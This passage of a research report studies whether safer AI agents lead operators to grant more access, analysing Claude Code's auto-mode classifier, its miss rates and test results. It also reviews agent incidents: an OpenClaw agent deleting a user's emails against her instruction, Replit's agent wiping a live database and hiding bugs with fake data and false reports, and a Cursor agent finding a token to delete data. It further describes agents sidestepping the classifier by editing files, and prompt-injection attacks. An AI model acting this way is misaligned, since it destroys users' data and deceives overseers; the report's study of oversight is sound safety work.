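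On questions without such a mistake, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% on questions with one. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%.

The drop in "always share" is modest, and the comparison may exaggerate it. Participants answered 15 questions in which the assistant made no mistake and only five in which it did, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" when it was wrong. The uneven split can't explain the rise in "never share", since they also had fewer chances to choose that. But a person who refuses to provide a passport number for a domestic flight may just be correctly refusing an unreasonable request. Lost trust would be clearer if they also became stricter about the next reasonable request.

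People can respond to a mistake only if they recognise it. When participants believed unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. If operators are similar, an agent could repeatedly take more than it needs without losing access, as long as its requests sound sensible.

The subject of the data seems to have mattered more than whether the assistant made mistakes. On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests concerning entertainment and 22.2% of those concerning finance, a large gap of 33 points for one assistant. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 8.4-point drop, because it compares shares of requests and the drop compares shares of people.

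People may also respond less to good behaviour than to bad. A blunder demands attention, while a month without blunders may pass unnoticed.

### What practitioners say about trust

Some of Anthropic's engineers describe a process much like risk compensation. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Many had begun by giving Claude simple tasks and moved on to harder ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, then following it even on their daily commute. Engineers kept most high-level design work for themselves, but many said this boundary was a "moving target" that shifted as models improved. In line with these accounts, company records show that the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human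 input rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people delegate more when agents get better. But the engineers mostly talked about whether Claude could do a job well and whether they could easily check the result, rather than whether it would avoid doing damage. One security engineer described a solution Claude proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague. An agent can become more impressive without becoming more careful, and less experienced engineers might trust it more for the wrong reason.

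They were also still cautious. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and they preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or had low stakes. An engineer who first widens an agent's permissions for throwaway code adds much less risk than one who starts with the customer database.

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about permissions. Of the 107 practitioners who answered those questions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or vendor, through either their own experience or its reputation, and 55.1% cited safeguards that limited risky actions. The second reason suggests that people may respond to protection around the agent as well as to the agent itself.

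More of them cared about limiting damage. In an isolated environment, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission, and 81.3% were more willing when access was clearly bounded. Operators who think this way would widen an agent's permissions mainly where a mistake would do little damage, so wider permissions would add less harm than expected from the number of unchecked actions.

Trust may have more effect on how closely people supervise agents. Of the respondents, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less after it had worked reliably several times. This comes close to the third link in the claim, because these people were responding to the agent's record. A similar share, 33.6%, said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but the interviews suggest that the main reason was familiarity, which increases with every prompt whether or not the agent improves.

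Deadlines, like trust, can lead operators to grant more. Besides the interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work, another approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. Respondents could choose several answers, and the same engineer may well be hurried, bored and impressed with the agent. The percentages measure how many people recognise each reason, but not how much each one changes what they grant.

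Salerno and colleagues also found limits that people might keep even if they trusted agents more. 61.7% of respondents said they would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of root access, which gives an agent full control of the machine. If people keep to these limits, wider permissions can cancel only part of a safety gain. But people don't always do what they say in a survey, and the respondents were thinking about the agents they had in 2026, so someone who ruled out root access then may feel differently after a year with a better agent.

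Operators can also learn from other people's experience. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This makes it harder to link permissions to the quality of a particular agent, since one widely reported accident could lead people to restrict every agent, including those that would not have caused it.

### Permission by task

People may trust an agent with only some of the things it can do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. Each student gave it five everyday tasks and, after each one, rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

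The average was 4.65 for an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 students raised concerns that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning unhappiness that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job competently. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

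High stakes alone don't explain the difference. The students also had the agent check which version of an assignment to submit. A mistake could have cost them a grade, but they gave this task the lowest approval score. The agent only identified the file, so they could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people want approval most when an action is irreversible and visible to others. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in several other ways, and the email task was also the one students thought the agent did worst.

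If operators share these preferences, they would loosen permissions unevenly as agents become more careful. They might quickly stop checking file searches and plans but still require approval for outgoing messages, which are among the hardest actions to undo.

The scores also suggest that one case of overreach may not make people stricter in general. If the students did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, they wanted slightly less approval for the three tasks after the email than for the file search before it. Those later tasks mostly involved advice, so the students may have seen little to fear. The sessions also lasted only about 45 minutes and used made-up documents and a test email account. People might react differently if an agent embarrassed them in front of a real professor.

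### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how careful an agent appears and then measures how much access people give it. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is the closest in form. In it, 113 people supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. One group had to approve each action, a second had an assistant that went ahead when it judged an action to fit their request and asked when it was unsure, and a third wrote standing rules for the assistant. The third group mostly wrote rules telling the assistant to ask, as Salerno and colleagues note. But everyone saw the same actions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have given a more careful assistant more freedom.

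Researchers could adapt a test designed for language models to study human operators. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test for risk compensation that presents a model with a risky choice, then states that a new rule has reduced the risk. If the model becomes more likely to take the risk, it is compensating. A version for operators could describe the same agent with a better or worse safety record and ask which permissions they would grant. This would be cheap to run, but it would again measure what people say about an agent they have never used.

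A stronger experiment would have people work with a real agent on test systems. Researchers would randomly give each operator one of four versions, all equally good at completing tasks:

| Version of the agent | When it stops to ask | Severe mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At harmless steps | Same as now |
| Hidden improvement | At harmless steps | Half as many |
| Visible improvement | Before risky steps | Half as many |
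| Appearance only | Before some risky steps | Same as now |

All four would stop equally often. If a cautious agent stopped more often than the others, operators might turn off its prompts out of irritation. Like the agent in the opening example, the appearance-only version might ask before every deletion but be no better at keeping files confidential.

All operators would start with the same permissions and could change them after a week or two. Operators can't easily notice the hidden improvement, so it doesn't meet Hedlund's visibility condition, one of several for risk compensation. If operators with the visible improvement granted more access than those with the hidden one, the likely reason would be that the agent seemed more careful.

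The same experiment could measure the offset. Suppose the baseline agent caused 100 units of harm on the test systems, the agent with the hidden improvement caused 50, and the agent with the visible improvement caused 70. Better judgment on its own would have removed 50 units, and wider permissions would have added back 20 of them, an offset of 40%. If the appearance-only version caused more harm than the baseline, the difference would measure the harm from trusting caution that doesn't make the agent safer.

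This experiment would need more people than the existing studies had. If 30% of operators with the hidden improvement chose auto-approve and 40% of those with the visible one did, researchers would need about 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Severe mistakes are also rare, so researchers would have to plant hazards in the test systems, such as a database that looks abandoned but is still in use.

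Vendors could test this on real work by giving a more careful model to a random half of their customers, leaving the default settings unchanged, and comparing the two groups' permissions over the next few months. The more careful model would probably also be more capable, which would make it harder to tell whether its carefulness caused any difference, but its users would have real deadlines and data to lose.

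Vendors may already have useful evidence in their records. Anthropic, for example, can analyse why Claude Code stops and how often users turn on auto-approve. It could check whether users loosen permissions sooner after the agent stops before a dangerous command than after it asks a pointless question. If they loosen them just as quickly after a pointless question, irritation would explain the change better than trust.

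## Does replacing approval prompts with automatic review reduce total harm?

Automatic review probably reduces total harm for operators who had been approving prompts without reading them, unless they respond by running their agents several times as much. For an operator who read every prompt carefully, it could increase harm. The best-documented case is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic removed approval steps for most users, partly on safety grounds, and published tests of how often the reviewing model misses a dangerous action. Nobody has published figures for total harm before and after the change.

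In this case the reviewer improved, so it can't show how operators respond when the agent itself becomes more careful. It is most useful for judging whether extra exposure outweighs a safety gain, because it quantifies one such gain and therefore how much extra exposure would cancel it.

### How the second model checks actions

Anthropic divides an agent's actions into three groups. The first is reading and searching files, along with anything the user has specifically allowed. The second is edits to files inside the project folder, which people can usually reverse with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of the code). Both groups go ahead without review. Everything else, including most system commands and changes outside the project, goes to the second model, called the classifier.

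The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't read files or command output, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

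The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic chose to include this second stage, which makes the review less strict but interrupts less often. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of real cases of overreach, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

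Much depends on whether the user authorised an action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full control of the account. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch.

When automatic review blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work.

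Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The firm in the opening example relied on those stops. An operator who switches to auto mode may therefore lose some of the agent's voluntary checks as well as the approval prompts.

For other operators, auto mode tightens control. Many Claude Code users had already bypassed prompts or written rules that let nearly any command through. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules, so the classifier now reviews commands that nobody was checking before.

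### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), but still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. It opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, Hall confirmed in *PSA* (2026) that auto mode had become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

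On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while unattended runs still started in manual mode.

Anthropic's advice on isolation loosened during this period. The documentation from after the August change does not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode, but describes it as an extra layer of defence. If the company dropped the recommendation because it had come to trust the classifier, that was risk compensation by the vendor, though possibly justified.

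Auto mode's blocking rules became looser in some ways and stricter in others. Early versions blocked any direct push to a project's main branch, the shared copy of the code that others build on, and later ones allow it by default. But Anthropic also added many new blocks, such as one on merging a code change that no human has approved. Counting the rules wouldn't show whether auto mode became stricter overall, because some matter far more than others.

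### How often people and auto mode miss danger

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first explanation of auto mode, and 97% according to figures it gave in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. The rate could even rise because the agent had become more careful. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

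Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

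| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Keeping the testers' approval alongside auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, raising the catch rate to 89.6%. When people review this badly, removing their prompts reduces protection very little, as long as the automatic check stays.

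The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits the older research on people who monitor reliable machines. Part of the fall could have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

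The planted commands were meant to look dangerous. Overreach is harder to recognise, because the same command may be fine if the user wanted it. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached in an employee's session, and auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as approval for a forced push, which overwrites the version on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed the benefits.

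### How much extra use would cancel the gain?

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. If each miss does the same damage on average, there would have to be 7.8 times as many dangerous attempts for auto mode to let through as much harm as the testers did.

If the firm's agents attempted 100 dangerous commands a month, engineers as inattentive as the testers would let 86 through, and auto mode would let 11 through. If the firm then gave its agents three times as much of the same work, they would attempt 300 dangerous commands and auto mode would let 33 through, still far fewer than 86. The extra work would offset only 29% of the safety gain.

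How much dangerous attempts would have to rise to cancel the gain from automatic review depends heavily on how well the operator was reviewing before. The table gives this break-even factor, first using auto mode's miss rate for the planted commands and then its miss rate for real overreach.

| Dangerous commands the person caught | Break-even if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even if auto mode misses 17% |
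|---|---|---|
| None (prompts bypassed) | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 13.6% (the testers) | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A figure below 1 means that auto mode lets through more harm even if the agent does no extra work. An engineer who catches 95% of dangerous commands lets five in 100 through, compared with 11 or 17 for auto mode. The right-hand column is rougher because nobody tested how many of the 52 overreach cases the testers would have caught. They might have missed even more of those than of the planted commands.

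If the agent also reached more valuable systems and each failure did a quarter more harm, the testers' break-even would fall from 7.8 to 6.3 times as much work. If the agent were more careful and attempted half as many dangerous commands per job, the firm could give it almost 16 times as much work before losing the whole gain.

The calculation also assumes that a person and auto mode review the same actions. But in manual mode the agent asks before it edits a file, while auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. Those edits can cause harm, since a project folder may contain settings that control a live system.

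### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's evidence from real use implies a smaller margin. The company analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data sharing. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

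Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a ratio of 2.6. If the same ratio held across all sessions, people would have to run 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode as with manual approval to produce the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions in each mode that were flagged. Suppose its systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 2% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions and 48 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, and the break-even would fall to 1.3. If the systems flagged 3% of auto mode sessions, 72 would be seriously harmful, more than in manual mode even with equal use. The systems may also flag auto mode sessions less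 often than manual ones, which would put the break-even above 2.6.

Users also chose their mode at that time, so the two groups probably differed in experience and in the work they did. Their agents may have differed too. Anthropic doesn't support auto mode on some older models, so manual sessions could include agents with worse judgment. Some of the gap might come from more careful agents in auto mode rather than from the reviewer.

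Leaving out harm that users asked for makes sense when counting overreach, but it can miss harm caused by risk compensation. An operator who feels protected may give bolder instructions, such as telling the agent to migrate a live database overnight. If the migration destroys data, the harm might count as something the user requested, even though the operator would never have requested the migration in manual mode.

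### Do agents do more once the prompts are gone?

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Although nine is more than 7.8, this doesn't show that the gain has gone, because longer stretches between interruptions don't necessarily mean more actions. Suppose a job takes 90 actions and the agent used to stop for approval after every ten. Without the prompts, it does all 90 in one stretch. That stretch is nine times as long, but the agent has taken no more actions than before and has had no more chances to do something dangerous.

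Anthropic also says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose by the same 25%, harm would still be about 16% of what the testers would have let through. However, one code change can take five actions or 500, and much of agents' work, such as research or looking through customer records, produces no code changes. The people who adopted auto mode may also have already been more productive.

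Exposure in auto mode includes both the consequential actions that never reach the classifier and those it wrongly allows. The two published figures include neither group.

Customers' accounts suggest that some of the work is new. The Nuro engineer who ran an agent overnight said that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload", and he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that the research-heavy stages of its development process weren't possible before. An engineer at Gusto said that because the blocks come when they should, his team has "the confidence to move quickly", which comes close to describing risk compensation in response to a better safeguard. Anthropic chose to publish these success stories, so they show that the response happens but not how common it is.

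OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar feature called Auto-review. OpenAI's documentation describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on changes who answers the agent's requests without opening up any new folders or network access. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that inside OpenAI the feature "increases our confidence in running long agentic tasks". Swapping reviewers can therefore lead people to run agents for longer, even if the agents' access stays the same.

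### What outside tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode soon after its launch. They wrote 128 requests for managing software systems. Each request had a clear goal but left the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

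More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up job, it often edited the underlying files instead, which had the same effect without being reviewed by the classifier. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

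Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their result contradicts the 17% miss rate. It supports Anthropic's explanation of its own misses, since the classifier seems weakest when it has to decide how much a vague request permits. At a miss rate of 81%, the break-even compared with having no check at all would be only 1.2. They tested an early version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since added many rules and moved it to a newer model.

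Auto mode's miss rate varies enormously with the kind of danger:

| Dangerous actions tested | Who ran the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research with Anthropic | 7% |
| Planted commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real overreach | Anthropic | 17% |
| Overreach on ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

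Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks it had withheld. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all the withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. So the classifier was learning something more general than the examples it had been shown, although neither company presents 7% as the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use.

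A later test comes closer to measuring harm because it looks at how whole tasks ended. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 682 programming tasks that could go wrong in specific ways, such as leaking a password or deleting data. With no approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% in auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter. An operator who switched from bypassing prompts to auto mode would lose that benefit by giving the agent a third more of these tasks.

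Auto mode also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 44.0%, and the agent declined or paused more often. Operators who find that frustrating have a reason to go back to no checks.

Wu, Chen and colleagues then hid the danger inside the tools that the agent had to run. The same rebuild command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval and still did so in 62.7% with auto mode. In one task, it ran a database migration exactly as the user had asked, and the migration also deleted three tables. A person who read only the command would probably have approved it too, so these results don't show that manual review is safer.

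They also don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it, because both the agent and the classifier were other companies' models, running inside Claude Code with auto mode's rules. The runs without approval used different software around the agent, which may account for part of the gap. The test had no human reviewers, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the 1,053 testers.

### Hijacked agents

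Automatic review also has to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% even with every approval step bypassed and no other safeguards. On this test, nearly all the protection came from the agent rather than the reviewer.

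Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI agent security, accepted in August that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he described an attack that he didn't see how any reviewer could stop. A malicious software package could tell the agent to use a second package to fetch some files before running its tests. The second package would secretly steal data, but the command would look like an ordinary project setup step.

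His own response was to look for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm. Someone who takes that view won't widen permissions much after a good test result.

### Objections to Anthropic's case

Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits when people use its agents more. It brought in outside firms for some of the work and published the 17% miss rate, but it also chose the comparisons. The main one is between auto mode and an average person clicking through approval prompts, and auto mode looks much weaker when compared with a careful reviewer.

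The testers had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer whose mistake could wipe out customers' records might read more closely than someone doing a paid study on a practice system. But people who know they are being evaluated may also try harder than usual. The 97% approval rate among real users is consistent with inattention, but it can't show how many dangerous commands they would have caught.

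Both the controlled test and the session data come from Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures it published with the October announcement apply only to coding. An agent that works in someone's email and calendar takes different actions, some of them harder to undo.

None of the tests measured total harm, but the staggered rollout might make it possible to do so. In August the default changed for the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and people who paid through the API stayed in manual mode unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic could compare how the number of consequential actions and serious incidents per user changed in each group over those weeks, rather than comparing levels, because the groups use agents differently. The new default moved people whether or not they trusted the agent, so any rise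 in use would be a response to the removal of prompts rather than a reason for it.

Auto mode may also be a poor default for some users. An engineer who always reviewed commands carefully and never changed the settings now starts in auto mode. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, and anyone who had set manual mode as their default keeps it, but careful reviewers who relied on the old default have to change the setting to keep the protection they had.

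Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some customers already keep manual review for riskier actions. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. A Nuro engineer does the same before the agent sends out code reviews in his name, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If most operators kept manual review for the actions that could do the most damage, longer runs on other tasks would add relatively little severe harm.

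That advice works only when the operator knows in advance that a task is high-stakes. An engineer can switch to manual mode before asking the agent to migrate the customer database, but has no reason to do so before asking it to tidy some test files. If the agent then mistakes a live database for a test copy, the classifier may be the only check left.

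## Does careful behaviour under narrow permissions predict careful behaviour under broad ones?

Careful behaviour under narrow permissions is some evidence of careful behaviour under broad ones, but weaker evidence than it seems after weeks of watching an agent do well. Severe failures are rare enough that an unsafe agent can go weeks without one, and broader access creates situations the agent hasn't faced before. An operator can therefore have an accurate record of everything an agent has done and still overestimate its safety. In the economic model, that overestimate can leave the operator worse off than with the old agent.

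### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the firm's engineers watch the new agent take 300 consequential actions on the test copy of the database, and none goes severely wrong. If each action had a 1% chance of going severely wrong, the chance of 300 clean actions in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An agent with a failure rate above 1% would produce this record less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

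After a large number n of clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A trial can be an action, a job or a whole run, as long as p is the failure rate for that same unit.

| Clean actions so far | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in the next 10,000 actions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
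| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. An agent that has taken 300 clean actions might fail only once in a million, but 300 actions are too few to show it. They are also too few to show that the new agent is better than the old one. In the first worked example, the old agent failed severely once in 10,000 actions and the new one once in 20,000. The old agent would have a 97% chance of completing 300 actions without a severe failure, and the new one a 98.5% chance, so the engineers would probably see a clean record from either.

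The firm would need to see about 30,000 actions without a severe failure to be confident, from that record alone, that the new agent fails less often than the old one. The new agent has only a 22% chance of passing this test, even though it is twice as safe.

Engineers also see minor events, such as the agent stopping to ask a question or changing a file it should have left alone. These happen more often than severe failures, so engineers can learn from them faster. But they predict severe failures well only if the two have similar causes.

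The 3/n rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure, that the trials are independent, and that future work resembles past work. The engineers learn less from 300 nearly identical clean-up jobs than from 300 varied ones. The third assumption fails when the firm widens the agent's permissions.

Suppose the agent fails severely only when it finds a stored password its job doesn't require, and then only one time in ten. On the test copy, it finds such a password in one job in 2,000, so it fails once in 20,000 jobs. On the live systems, it finds one in every 200 jobs, so it fails once in 2,000. The agent hasn't changed, but it fails ten times as often, and no number of failure-free jobs on the test copy would have revealed the new rate.

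### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

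The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she told it to "Confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

In a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit within what the model can process at once. She said compaction had removed her instruction to wait. She had already deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, though she wondered whether she had missed one.

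If Yue is right about the cause, the workflow's weeks of success on the test inbox provided almost no evidence about this danger, because that inbox was too small to make the agent lose its instructions. Even hundreds of successful trials on inboxes that small would not have tested for it.

The test also didn't reveal a weakness in her safeguard. Her approval rule was a sentence in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. The rule worked about as well as a real approval prompt as long as the agent could still read it.

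Yue's case is good evidence that a person can broaden an agent's access because it has behaved well. Her confidence in the agent grew during those weeks even though the agent hadn't improved, and risk compensation depends on what the operator believes. Still, people set up test inboxes to move on to real ones, so she may have planned the switch from the start.

The case is weaker evidence of severe harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent as having "attempted" to delete emails, and the reports rely on Yue's own posts and give no count of messages she permanently lost. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) says that when she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

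### Why other agents had so much access

In three other well-known incidents, the agent also had more access than it needed, but there is no evidence that anyone granted the extra access because the agent had behaved well.

| Incident | What the agent could damage | Why it had that access | Was earlier good conduct the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue, February 2026 | Her real inbox | She connected it after weeks of good results | Apparently, at least in part |
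| Replit, July 2025 | A live company database | The platform didn't properly separate test and live data | Not shown, and the agent had already misbehaved |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A live service for tracking cloud costs | It had an engineer's permissions, which were too broad | Not shown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its backups | It found an access token in an unrelated file | No |

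Replit's agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but nothing in the system enforced it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which suggests that the product's design had given the agent access to the live database. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

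Lemkin was enthusiastic at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that, before the deletion, he found the agent hiding bugs with fake data and false reports. Tom's Hardware notes that he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the day before he discovered the deletion, partly because he liked its writing and its responses to his ideas. So he kept using the agent despite its bad record, perhaps because he was impressed by what it could build.

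The Amazon incident interrupted one service in one region. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment. Amazon says the cause was a misconfigured role rather than AI, and that the same could happen with any tool or manual work.

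The two accounts differ on what was to blame but agree that the access was too broad. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and Amazon told the newspaper that these were "broader" than expected. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon has since made mandatory for access to live systems. One senior employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That suggests some trust in the agent, but neither account explains its basis.

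PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is its founder's account of how an agent deleted the company's live data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job on a test system when a login failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and looked for a token, a kind of password for software, that would let it do so. It found one created for managing web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored beside the live data.

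Crane says he didn't know that the token could delete anything and would never have stored it if he had known. He complains that Railway, the company that hosted the data, didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab gives Railway's view in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that the company did offer them but hadn't made the choice obvious. On either account, nobody decided that the agent had earned this access.

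Railway eventually recovered the data. Before that, some of Crane's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Much of the immediate harm therefore fell on businesses that had no say in how PocketOS used its agent.

Crane stresses that he was using the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. Confidence in the model and the rules might have made him less careful about what else the agent could reach, but he doesn't say so. News reports also tend to explain what broke in more detail than why somebody allowed the access. Trust may therefore have played a part that nobody recorded, but four famous cases can't show how often this happens.

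Accidental access can still make risk compensation more dangerous. A trusted agent that runs all night has more chances to come across a forgotten token than one that works for ten minutes under supervision. Its operator may believe that only the running time has changed, when the agent's permissions were always much broader than the operator realised.

### How often agents overreach in tests

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often agents overreach when no technical barrier stops them. They turned 44 real cases, from sources such as news reports and online forums, into 286 tasks, and specified in advance which actions in each task would exceed the user's instructions. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing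 sensitive code.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort, using three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations where agents had gone wrong before, so these aren't rates for everyday work. Each task also had a five-minute limit.

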